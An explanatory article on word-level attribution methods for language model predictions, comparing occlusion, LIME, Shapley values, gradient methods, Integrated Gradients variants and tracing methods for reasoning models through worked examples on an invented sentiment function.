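# Reliability of word-level attribution explanations for pretrained language model predictions

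## What does a word-level attribution claim about a prediction?

A word-level attribution explains a single prediction by a language model. It gives each input word a number, the attribution score, for how much that word raised or lowered a chosen output of the model. Software usually shows the scores as colour, with stronger shades for larger numbers. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for such explanations, gives a simple example. It uses a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, that was trained to recognise emotions. For the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", the model predicts joy, and "thrilled" has the strongest highlight.

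Few people would dispute that highlight, but a highlight on "unpredictable" is harder to interpret. An "unpredictable plot" is usually praise for a film, while "unpredictable steering" is a complaint about a car. Both phrases can appear in the input to a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts text into positive and negative, and an attribution can highlight "unpredictable" in both.

In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), Turney introduced this pair of phrases to explain why a program should not judge an adjective on its own. Turney's program classified 410 customer reviews of cars, banks, films and travel destinations by counting how often two-word phrases from each review appeared on the web near "excellent" and near "poor". It got 84% of the car reviews right but only 66% of the film reviews, partly because good films can contain unpleasant things. One five-star review of *The Matrix*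 praised a character for seeming "even more evil", and the phrase "more evil" got a strongly negative score.

### How a language model classifies text

Current models use the surrounding words without anyone picking out phrases for them. A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to guess words in a large body of text. *Masked Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), distinguishes two versions of this task. A left-to-right model predicts the next word from the words before it, while a masked model such as BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Most of the evidence on word-level attribution comes from BERT and close relatives such as RoBERTa, which are far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots.

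To make a word-guessing model of BERT's size classify reviews, a developer usually fine-tunes it. This means adding a small output layer with one number per class and continuing the training on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. The developer can instead cast the task as word prediction, an approach that Jurafsky and Martin (2024) describe for left-to-right models in *Fine-Tuning and Masked Language Models*. For example, the developer might end the input with "The sentiment of this review is" and compare how probable the model makes "positive" and "negative" as the next word. This is a simple form of prompting, and it leaves the model unchanged.

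In either case, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* gives the example of "annoyingly", which can become "annoying" and "ly", or "annoy", "ing" and "ly", depending on the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model then looks up an input vector for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. Lecture slides from the University of Ottawa compare this fixed vector to a dictionary entry. Each layer of the model then updates the vector with information from the other tokens, producing a contextual representation that stands for a single occurrence of the word in a single sentence.

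"Unpredictable" enters the model as the same vector whether the next word is "plot" or "steering", but the last layer produces a different vector for it in each case. If the model separates praise from complaint, it does so between the input and the last layer. An attribution method assigns its score to the input word.

### The output that a score refers to

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution explains one of these logits or probabilities, called the target output, by giving each word a score. A positive score means that the word raised the target output, and a negative score means that the word lowered it.

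In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) measured how each word in a news sentence affected the probability that two RoBERTa-type classifiers assigned to the class "biased". Words shown in red raised that probability and words shown in blue lowered it. The colours would have been swapped if the explanations had used the probability of "not biased" instead.

A word's attribution score can change sign depending on whether it is computed for a logit or a probability. In an invented example, a classifier gives a review logits of 1.5 for positive and −0.5 for negative without the word "unpredictable", and 2.0 and 1.0 with it. The word raises the positive logit by 0.5, so its score for that logit is positive. But it raises the negative logit by 1.5, so the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.73, and the word's score for that probability is negative. Both scores are correct because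 they measure the word's effect on different outputs. Poché and colleagues make logits the default in their library because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes.

Other targets are possible. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares scores for the top class with scores for the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A score for the loss depends on the correct label as well as on the model. When a model generates text, every new token is a separate prediction with its own attribution. *DePass* (2025) scores the prompt "The capital of France is" once with "Paris" as the target and once with "known". A heat-map is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows its target.

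A large score also does not mean that the prediction is right. One of Ghosh's two classifiers had larger word scores, on average, in sentences it wrongly flagged as biased than in sentences it flagged correctly, while the other showed the opposite pattern. The comparison includes only 37 wrongly flagged sentences for one model and 12 for the other, but it is enough to show that a strong highlight should not be read as a sign of a correct prediction.

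### From token scores to word scores

Many methods do not produce word scores directly. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, can return a number for every dimension of every input vector. *A Multilingual Perspective* tests two ways of combining these into one number. The mean keeps the sign, but the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) is never negative, so a heat-map built with it can show that "unpredictable" mattered but not in which direction.

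When the tokenizer splits a word, the scores of its pieces must also be combined, and the method varies. Ghosh uses SHAP, whose scores sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and adds the pieces' scores together, which preserves that total. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which works with BERT, takes the maximum. Interpreto's *API* documentation lists the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and "signed max" as options for gradient-based methods, and its *Integrated Gradients* page gives the mean as the default.

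These rules can rank words differently from the same token scores. Suppose a review contains "annoyingly slow and dull", and the target is the logit for the negative class. The tokenizer splits "annoyingly" into "annoy", "ing" and "ly", with invented scores of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.00. "Slow" and "dull" are single tokens with scores of 0.40 and 0.55.

| Word | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| annoyingly | 0.60 (1st) | 0.20 (3rd) | 0.50 (2nd) |
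| dull | 0.55 (2nd) | 0.55 (1st) | 0.55 (1st) |
| slow | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.40 (2nd) | 0.40 (3rd) |

"Annoyingly" ranks first, last or in the middle depending on how its token scores are combined, even though the model and the attribution method stay the same. Summing can favour words with many pieces, while averaging lowers a word's score if it has an ending like "ly" that contributes nothing. The results differ even more when pieces have opposite signs. For example, scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add up to zero, but their maximum is 0.5. If the token scores are shares of the output, as SHAP's are, the sum is the natural choice because it gives the word's whole share. The best choice is less clear for other methods. The choice matters most for rare words, names and technical terms, which split most often and are common in text from a domain unfamiliar to the model.

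Merging token scores into a word score also hides how the scores were distributed within the word. *DePass* shows scores for "Catalonia" both as one word and as the tokens "Catal" and "onia". It explains that scores can spread across the pieces of a word, while a high score on one piece may mark the fragment that triggers the model's memory of the whole word. Methods that remove or mask text can avoid merging by hiding the whole word at once, as they do in Interpreto. This measures the joint effect of the pieces, which need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

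### Influence, sense and concept

Suppose a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews labels the sentence "The car has unpredictable steering" as positive, and "unpredictable" has the highest attribution score. A reader could take this score as evidence that the word influenced the output, that the model used a particular sense of the word, or that the word expresses a concept the model relies on, but attribution methods compute only influence.

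Researchers also define the task in terms of influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines token attribution as finding the earlier tokens that influence a language model to generate a given sequence. The direct way to find them is to remove tokens and measure what changes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) similarly treats a heat-map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the decision.

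Even this modest claim assumes that parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heat-maps rest on this assumption, but they do not endorse it. The assumption is doubtful for a phrase like "unpredictable steering", because what the adjective contributes should depend on the noun. Methods also define a contribution differently, so similar scores from two methods can mean different things, as Poché and colleagues warn.

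The claim about sense goes further, because the score doesn't establish which meaning of "unpredictable" the classifier used. A positive score could reflect the sense common in film reviews, "full of surprises", but it could also arise if the classifier had only learned that this word form appears in positive reviews and made no use of the word after it. A negative score would be ambiguous too. The classifier might have used the fact that unpredictability is a fault in steering, or the word might only have appeared in enough complaints about films.

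Many words have several senses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, mention "mouse", the rodent or the computer device, and "bank", the financial institution or the sloping mound. Linguists call words with unrelated senses, like "bank", homonyms, and words with related senses polysemes, like "mouse", since the device was named after the animal. "Unpredictable" is a borderline case. A dictionary could cover both uses with one definition, "hard to foresee", but the evaluation flips between them. *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, a later paper by Turney and Michael Littman, softens the contrast a little by calling the film use positive "(or neutral)". Still, the evaluation is the part of the meaning that matters for a sentiment classifier, so "unpredictable" counts as ambiguous here.

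A concept is a unit of meaning that people recognise and that words can express, such as praise or agency. *Application of Integrated Gradients Explainability to Sociopsychological Semantic Markers* (Aghababaei, 2025) scores the words behind the output of BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that detects agency, the capacity for goal-directed action, in text. The thesis proposes using high-scoring words to extend psychologists' dictionaries. This is a sensible way to collect candidates, but a word can raise an agency score either because it expresses agency or because it accompanied agentic sentences in the training data, and the score is the same in both cases. SHAP gave each word only a number, and Ghosh took a similar step in describing top-scoring words such as "boasted", "bloated" and "dubious" as emotional and evaluative language.

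Finding out which words a model groups together requires looking at its internal vectors. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) clusters BERT's contextual representations and asks people what the words in each cluster share. Some clusters contain names of ice-hockey teams or words beginning with "anti", while in others people find nothing in common. A word's grouping can also change between layers of the same model, which its attribution score does not show. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) follows a highlighted word through a classifier's layers. At layer 0, its cluster held forms of the verb "sit", which did not fit the word's use in the sentence. By layer 6, most of the cluster matched the sentence's sentiment, and the last layer's cluster fitted best.

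### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with people's highlights. Most people would highlight "unpredictable" in the sentence about steering, so an explanation that also highlights it will score well, even if the classifier responded to "car".

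Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but entirely unfaithful. Its heat-map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew what the model had done would not need the explanation. Unfaithful explanations can have serious consequences, as in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the reasons.

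Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there is always some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions and their graded view.

Readers can misinterpret even a faithful score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff (2022) asked crowdworkers to interpret highlighted texts in English and German. Features of the text and its display distorted how important the words seemed to them. Replacing the colours with bar charts reduced some of the distortion.

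## How are the scores computed?

An attribution method compares the model's output on the real text with its output on altered versions of the text, or measures how fast the output changes as the input vectors change. A small invented function shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose that a sentiment classifier's logit for "positive" depends on only three words:

f = 2 · unpredictable · plot − 2 · unpredictable · steering

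Each word in the formula stands for a number that is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it does not. "Unpredictable plot" gets an output of 2, "unpredictable steering" gets −2, and any one of the words alone gets 0. The noun determines whether "unpredictable" raises or lowers the output. A classifier that handles both phrases correctly must combine the two words in a similar way, although BERT does not contain this formula.

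### Hiding one word at a time

Occlusion is the simplest method. It runs the model on the full text, hides one word, runs the model again and subtracts:

score(i) = F(x) − F(x with word i hidden)

Occlusion scores each word by hiding it and measuring how much the target output changes. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full text and one with each word hidden. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models offered online without their weights. The user has to decide how to hide a word. Deleting it shifts the words after it, while replacing it with a mask token keeps their positions but works only in models that have such a token.

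In "unpredictable plot", hiding "unpredictable" lowers the output from 2 to 0, so the word's occlusion score is +2. Hiding "plot" has the same effect, so "plot" also scores +2. The scores add up to 4, although the output is only 2, because hiding either word removes the whole output.

Hiding related words together can avoid this problem. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes an open-source attribution library, suggests grouping a city with its state, or a name with its pronoun, and giving each group one score. The group "unpredictable plot" scores +2, which matches the output, but this score no longer distinguishes the adjective from the noun.

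### Hiding many combinations of words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates any classifier in the neighbourhood of one input with a simpler model that people can read. For text, the simpler model is usually a weighted sum of the words present. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words hidden, runs the classifier on each copy, and then fits the function

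g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if not. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) · [F(z) − g(z)]² over all the copies, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficient wᵢ is the score of word i. The cost is one run per copy, and LIME, like occlusion, needs only outputs.

"Unpredictable plot" has four possible copies. The full text has an output of 2, and the other three have an output of 0. If all four count equally, the best fit is g = −0.5 + 1 · unpredictable + 1 · plot, so each word scores +1. The fit is off by 0.5 on all four outputs because a sum of separate word effects cannot reproduce a product.

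LIME's scores also depend on how the copies are weighted. If the full text has a weight of 1, each one-word copy 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, both scores rise to 1.6. As the weight of the empty copy approaches zero, the scores approach occlusion's +2. Depending on these weights, which a heat-map does not show, LIME can split the credit between the two words or come close to counting it twice.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method starts with every word hidden and puts the words back one at a time, recording how much the output changes when each word arrives. It then averages over all possible orders:

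score(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all n! orders of [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

For a given order of the words, S is the set of words that come before word i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. For example, "unpredictable plot" has two possible orders. If "unpredictable" comes first, it adds 0 to the output and "plot" then adds 2. If "plot" comes first, it adds 0 and "unpredictable" then adds 2. Each word therefore adds 1 on average.

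A ten-word sentence has 3,628,800 word orders and 1,024 subsets of words, so software usually tries only a sample of them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that even one order takes about one model run per word. Some of the texts with words hidden may also be unlike anything in the training data. *TracLLM*, which traces a model's output back to passages in its context, reports that existing methods such as Shapley values perform poorly on long contexts, take too much computation, or both. SHAP, the family of methods that Ghosh used on news sentences, approximates Shapley values. Its variant KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

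A Shapley value also depends on how a word's absence is defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three common definitions. For example, to remove "unpredictable" from "unpredictable plot", one can replace it with a fixed filler such as a mask token, average over words drawn at random, or average over words that fit the rest of the text, such as "gripping" or "thin". The last two methods agree only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. "Unpredictable" could raise the positive logit compared with a mask token but lower it compared with "gripping".

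### Gradients

Gradient methods compute scores from the model's gradients instead of hiding words. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ is the rate at which the output F changes when xᵢⱼ, the j-th number in word i's input vector, changes slightly. The algorithm used to train the network can compute the gradients for every word in one forward and one backward pass. For a long text, this takes far less computation than hiding words, but the backward pass requires access to the model's weights.

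Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the number it refers to and adds up the products within a word:

score(i) = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ · ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ

In the example, the presence variables take the place of the vectors. The gradient for "unpredictable" is 2 · plot − 2 · steering, which equals 2 for the text "unpredictable plot". The gradient for "plot" is also 2. Both inputs are 1, so multiplying by them gives scores of +2 and +2. This again counts the credit twice, because each gradient is computed with the other word fully present. The plain gradient also gives −2 to "steering", which is not in the text, because adding it would lower the output. Multiplying by its input of 0 removes that score.

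A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can make an important word look irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the whole output. A classifier that is nearly certain of its answer can behave similarly, because its probability is close to 1 and hardly moves when any one vector changes a little.

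### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by collecting gradients on the way to the real input as well as at the end. It starts from a baseline input x′, such as a vector of zeros for every word, and moves in a straight line to the real vectors x:

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

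The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points and multiplying the result by the distance from the baseline to the real text. A word's score is the sum of the resulting numbers in its vector. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so IG also requires access to the model's weights.

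For "unpredictable plot", both presence variables equal α along the path. The gradient for each word is 2α, which averages 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, so each word scores +1. Approximating this average with only 20 steps, the last at the real text, gives 1.05 for each word.

The exact scores add up to 2, the output minus the baseline output. This property is called completeness:

Σᵢ score(i) = F(x) − F(x′)

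Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values give scores that add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline input. Scores from occlusion and gradient times input generally do not. Developers can use this property to check an IG calculation, which probably needs more steps if the sum is far from the difference in outputs.

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but does not determine how it is divided among the words. Scores of +2 for "unpredictable" and 0 for "plot" would also satisfy it. IG and Shapley values happen to agree on this product, but they do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, for inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. IG gives all the credit to the first input, since only that one limits the result, while Shapley values give each input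 half. The researchers call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Sundararajan et al. (2017) argued that integrated gradients (IG) is the only method based on a single path that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of conditions that only IG satisfies. Such proofs help in deciding which properties a method should have, but a method can have all of them and still use a poor baseline.

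### The choice of baseline input

The zero vector is a common baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector can represent a word with no importance. They acknowledge that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also points out that IG multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline, so an input number close to zero gets almost no score, whatever its role in the model.

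*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) compared two special tokens as baselines. The padding token, which fills up short texts, has an untrained vector that might lie close to some words and far from others. The mask token is a better candidate for "no particular word" because it stood in for many different words during pretraining. The paper measured comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the predicted probability when the top-scored words are removed. For IG on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.251 with the padding token and 0.445 with the mask token.

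The baseline can also change the score in the example. If the baseline hides both words, IG gives "unpredictable" +1. If it keeps "plot" and hides only "unpredictable", then "unpredictable" is the only word that differs from the input, so by completeness its score rises to +2. Both scores are correct for their own baselines.

### Paths through vectors that are no word

IG was designed for inputs that can vary smoothly, like the brightness of a pixel. For example, the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker version of the photograph. With text, however, the midpoint between the zero vector and the vector for "unpredictable" usually doesn't correspond to any word. The model has learned to process the vectors in its vocabulary, so its gradients at other points may reflect behaviour that no real text would trigger.

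Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the input word, their method does the following:

1. It searches the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for a suitable "anchor" word.
2. It adjusts any number in the anchor's vector that falls outside the range between the current word and the baseline, so that the path never doubles back.
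3. It uses the adjusted vector as the next point on the path and repeats the search from the anchor.

The score is then the sum, over the points k on the path, of the gradient at each point times the step to the next:

DIGᵢ = Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

In this formula, i refers to one number in the vector, so a word's score is again a sum. Completeness still holds for the exact integral.

Sanyal and Ren measured this problem by averaging the distance from each point on the path to the nearest real word vector. For BERT on film-review sentences, the average was 0.302 with IG and 0.249 or 0.173 with their method, depending on how it chose its anchors. Their method did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The models were all sentiment classifiers of BERT's size or smaller. However, Sanyal and Ren found only a weak correlation between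 how close the path stayed to real words and how well the method scored.

Enguehard repeated the comparison using the mask token as the baseline, and the ranking reversed, with plain IG scoring higher on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. In these tests, the choice of baseline mattered more than routing the path through real words.

Enguehard's own explanation for IG's weakness is that it moves all the words at the same time. Halfway along the path, the model sees half of "unpredictable" next to half of "plot", and the meaning of such a sentence is anyone's guess. Sequential IG therefore moves one word at a time. For word i, the baseline x̄ⁱ is the real sentence with a mask token in place of that word:

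SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

The method then adds up the numbers within the word's vector and divides by a norm computed over the whole text.

Before that division, the result is the same as occlusion. To see why, write h(α) for the model's output at the point α on the path. Only word i's vector is moving, so the chain rule of calculus gives

h′(α) = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) · ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ

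Adding up SIGᵢⱼ over the word's vector therefore means integrating h′ from 0 to 1, which gives h(1) − h(0), or

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the output on the real text minus the output with word i masked, which is what occlusion computes with the same mask token. The final division rescales every score in the text by the same factor, so it does not change their order. If the integral is exact, Sequential IG and occlusion give the same ranking of words (or word pieces, if the method scores those separately).

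Apart from numerical error, unnormalised Sequential IG gives the same scores as occlusion with a mask token, so evidence for one is also evidence for the other. Enguehard did not test occlusion but reports that Sequential IG did better than IG in most settings, for example with a comprehensiveness of 0.392 against 0.345 for BERT on film-review sentences. Occlusion needs one extra run per word, whereas Sequential IG needs dozens of gradient computations. Enguehard reports that Sequential IG took around five days on 2,000 longer film reviews for BERT on a single graphics card. In the running example, unnormalised Sequential IG gives +2 and +2, so its scores do not add up to the output either.

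### Attention scaled by its gradient

Another family of methods uses the model's attention weights. In each layer, several attention heads decide how much information each position takes from every other position. The weight aₜₛ is the share that position t takes from position s. A large weight shows where information came from, but gives no indication of whether it raised or lowered the target output. Multiplying by the gradient adds that:

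score(s) = Σ over heads and positions t of aₜₛ · ∂F/∂aₜₛ

Versions differ in which layers they include and whether they discard negative products. Computing the scores takes one forward pass and one backward pass, and the user needs access to the model's weights and attention values.

The gradient also makes the score specific to one target. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 as the next word. The model would probably attend to tokens relevant to both, so raw attention cannot explain why it chose "cat" over "dog". The gradient of the logit for "cat" can at least separate the two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that attention weights miss effects that arise from tokens acting together, and a single gradient does not fix this.

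Ambiguous words pose a further problem. After the first layer, the contextual representation at the position of "unpredictable" may already include information from "plot". When a later layer attends to that position, it may therefore draw on both words, but the heat map colours only "unpredictable". Researchers still use these scores on recent models. For example, *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, by Xu, Pan and colleagues, pools them into maps of how each step of a model's reasoning draws on earlier steps.

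### How the methods divide the credit

The invented function has no attention layers, so it has no attention scores, but the other methods can be compared on it directly. Each pair of scores lists the adjective's score first and the noun's second.

| Method | Cost for n words | Needs weights | "unpredictable plot" (output 2) | "unpredictable steering" (output −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | n + 1 runs | No | +2, +2 | −2, −2 |
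| Gradient times input | 1 run, 1 backward pass | Yes | +2, +2 | −2, −2 |
| Sequential IG, unnormalised | n × steps, each with a backward pass | Yes | +2, +2 | −2, −2 |
| LIME, four copies weighted equally | 1 run per copy | No | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Shapley values, exact | Up to 2ⁿ runs | No | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| IG from zero | Often 20–300 steps, each with a backward pass | Yes | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |

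Every method correctly gives "unpredictable" a positive score beside "plot" and a negative one beside "steering". But every method also gives the noun the same score as the adjective, either by splitting the credit between the two words or by giving each word full credit. A reader who saw "plot" highlighted in strong green might conclude that the classifier treats "plot" as positive, when the function gives no value to "plot" alone.

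Opposite effects can also cancel in a word's score. For "The plot and the steering are unpredictable", the function returns 2 − 2 = 0. All six methods, with LIME now using all eight copies, give "plot" a positive score, "steering" a negative one and "unpredictable" exactly zero, even though neither noun would have any effect without the adjective.

### Redundant words and GIM

Words that can replace each other cause the opposite error. Suppose the logit for "negative" rises by 2 if a review contains "dull", "boring", or both. In a review with both words, hiding either one changes nothing, so occlusion gives each a score of 0. If the function is 2 · (dull + boring − dull · boring), gradient times input gives 0 as well. Shapley values and IG from zero give +1 to each.

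In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found a version of this problem in the attention layers of large language models. A softmax function turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to one, so lowering the weight on one position raises the weights on the others. In their example, two positions carry the same information and have weights of 0.5 each. Suppressing either one shifts its weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient for each raw score is close to zero. They call this "self-repair".

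GIM makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the model's predictions as they are:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher "temperature", which spreads the attention more evenly, so that the gradients of similar positions are less likely to cancel out.
- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation, a step that keeps vectors at a standard size, as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities.

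Halving the gradient at a product would reduce the scores for "unpredictable" and "plot" from +2 each to +1 each, matching IG with only one backward pass.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and it did best in most of their faithfulness comparisons. The temperature change sometimes made results worse on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they could not explain why. They also say they cannot prove that the improvement comes from correcting self-repair.

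Occlusion measures what would happen without a word, while GIM tries to measure what the word contributed to the computation that took place. A word that changes nothing when removed therefore scores zero under occlusion but can score above zero under GIM. Edin and colleagues defend giving such a word credit with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. Both soldiers are responsible, although removing one bullet would not have saved the prisoner.

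### When the model's output becomes its input

A classifier gives one answer to a fixed text, but a chatbot writes its answer token by token and adds each token to the input for the next, so "the input" is ambiguous. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things: the number to explain (such as a logit or a probability), what to hold fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

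Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive scores and the French words stay fixed, the credit goes mostly to "black". Both results are correct answers to different questions. A third option is to explain the whole French sentence at once, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

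log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, the target is the same quantity when a user supplies an output text.

Nguyen measured how the choice of which tokens can receive scores affects the results on OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, using IG and 120 short questions. When all earlier tokens could receive scores, the model's own answer so far received 29% of the total on average, the question received 25%, and formatting tokens that mark the start of the text or the speaker's turn received 36%. Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to conclude that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit went to the model's own words. Someone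 who makes this mistake while investigating a false statement in a summary could wrongly rule out the source document as the cause.

The choice between a logit and a probability also affects how prompt tokens are ranked. For the same generated token, the rankings by logit and by probability had a correlation of only 0.62. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by offering separate gradient scores for one logit, for the whole distribution over next tokens and for the model's uncertainty.

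Even the completeness check can fail on a newer model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. This selection can switch abruptly along IG's path, and the gradients do not capture the resulting jumps in the output. In Nguyen's test, the typical mismatch between the scores and the change in output was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps, the usual advice, did not reliably help. Holding the selection fixed reduced the mismatch to 17% at 200 steps. The mismatch was a poor guide to how good the token ranking was, so a failed check is not a reason to discard the scores.

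Outsiders cannot run these gradient methods on a model whose developer keeps the weights private, but they can still change the prompt and observe the output. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) presents a method that uses only these queries. The method must convert the difference between two output texts into a number, and it needs many queries for long prompts.

### Reasoning text that absorbs the credit

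Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Suppose someone asks such a model to classify "The car has unpredictable steering", and it writes "Unreliable steering is a safety fault, so the review is negative" before answering. An attribution for the answer "negative" may give "fault" a high score and "unpredictable" a very low one, even if "unpredictable" led the model to write "fault".

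Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, observed this effect in Qwen-3 8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the attribution for the final answer, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant input tokens in the top 10% of the ranking fell from 26% to below 10%, even though the ranking excluded the model's own words.

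Their method, FlashTrace, follows the credit backwards in stages. It first scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer. It then takes the reasoning tokens, weighted by the scores they have just received, as the new target and scores the tokens that contributed to them. With one such extra stage, the final score of an input token is

final score = first score + ρ × second score

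where ρ is the share of the credit that went to the reasoning in the first stage. If the input got 10% at first and the reasoning 90%, and the second stage traces 40% of the reasoning's credit to the input, the input's total rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46%.

FlashTrace saves time by treating a whole stretch of text as one target. It adds up the attention from all the target's tokens to an earlier token, then computes that earlier token's contribution once instead of separately for each target token. For a target of 5,000 tokens, this took less than 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative that Pan and colleagues tested.

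FlashTrace scores a token by how much its vector contributes to the vectors the method is tracing, and replaces negative values with zero. The score could therefore show that "unpredictable" mattered to the answer "negative", but not whether it supported or opposed that answer. FlashTrace also follows only a few stages. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, criticises this limit and adds up the contributions along all direct and indirect routes. Walker and Ewetz (2025) had taken a similar approach in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, with a graph that links each generated part to the prompt and to everything the model wrote before it.

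*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restores the sign by starting from a measured difference. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text token, keeping the model's original response in place both times. A single backward pass then divides the change in that response's log-probability among the tokens, using the actual change between the two runs at each step of the computation instead of the gradient. When two quantities that both changed are multiplied, each gets half of their joint effect. For "unpredictable plot", with zero as the reference, this rule gives +1 and +1.

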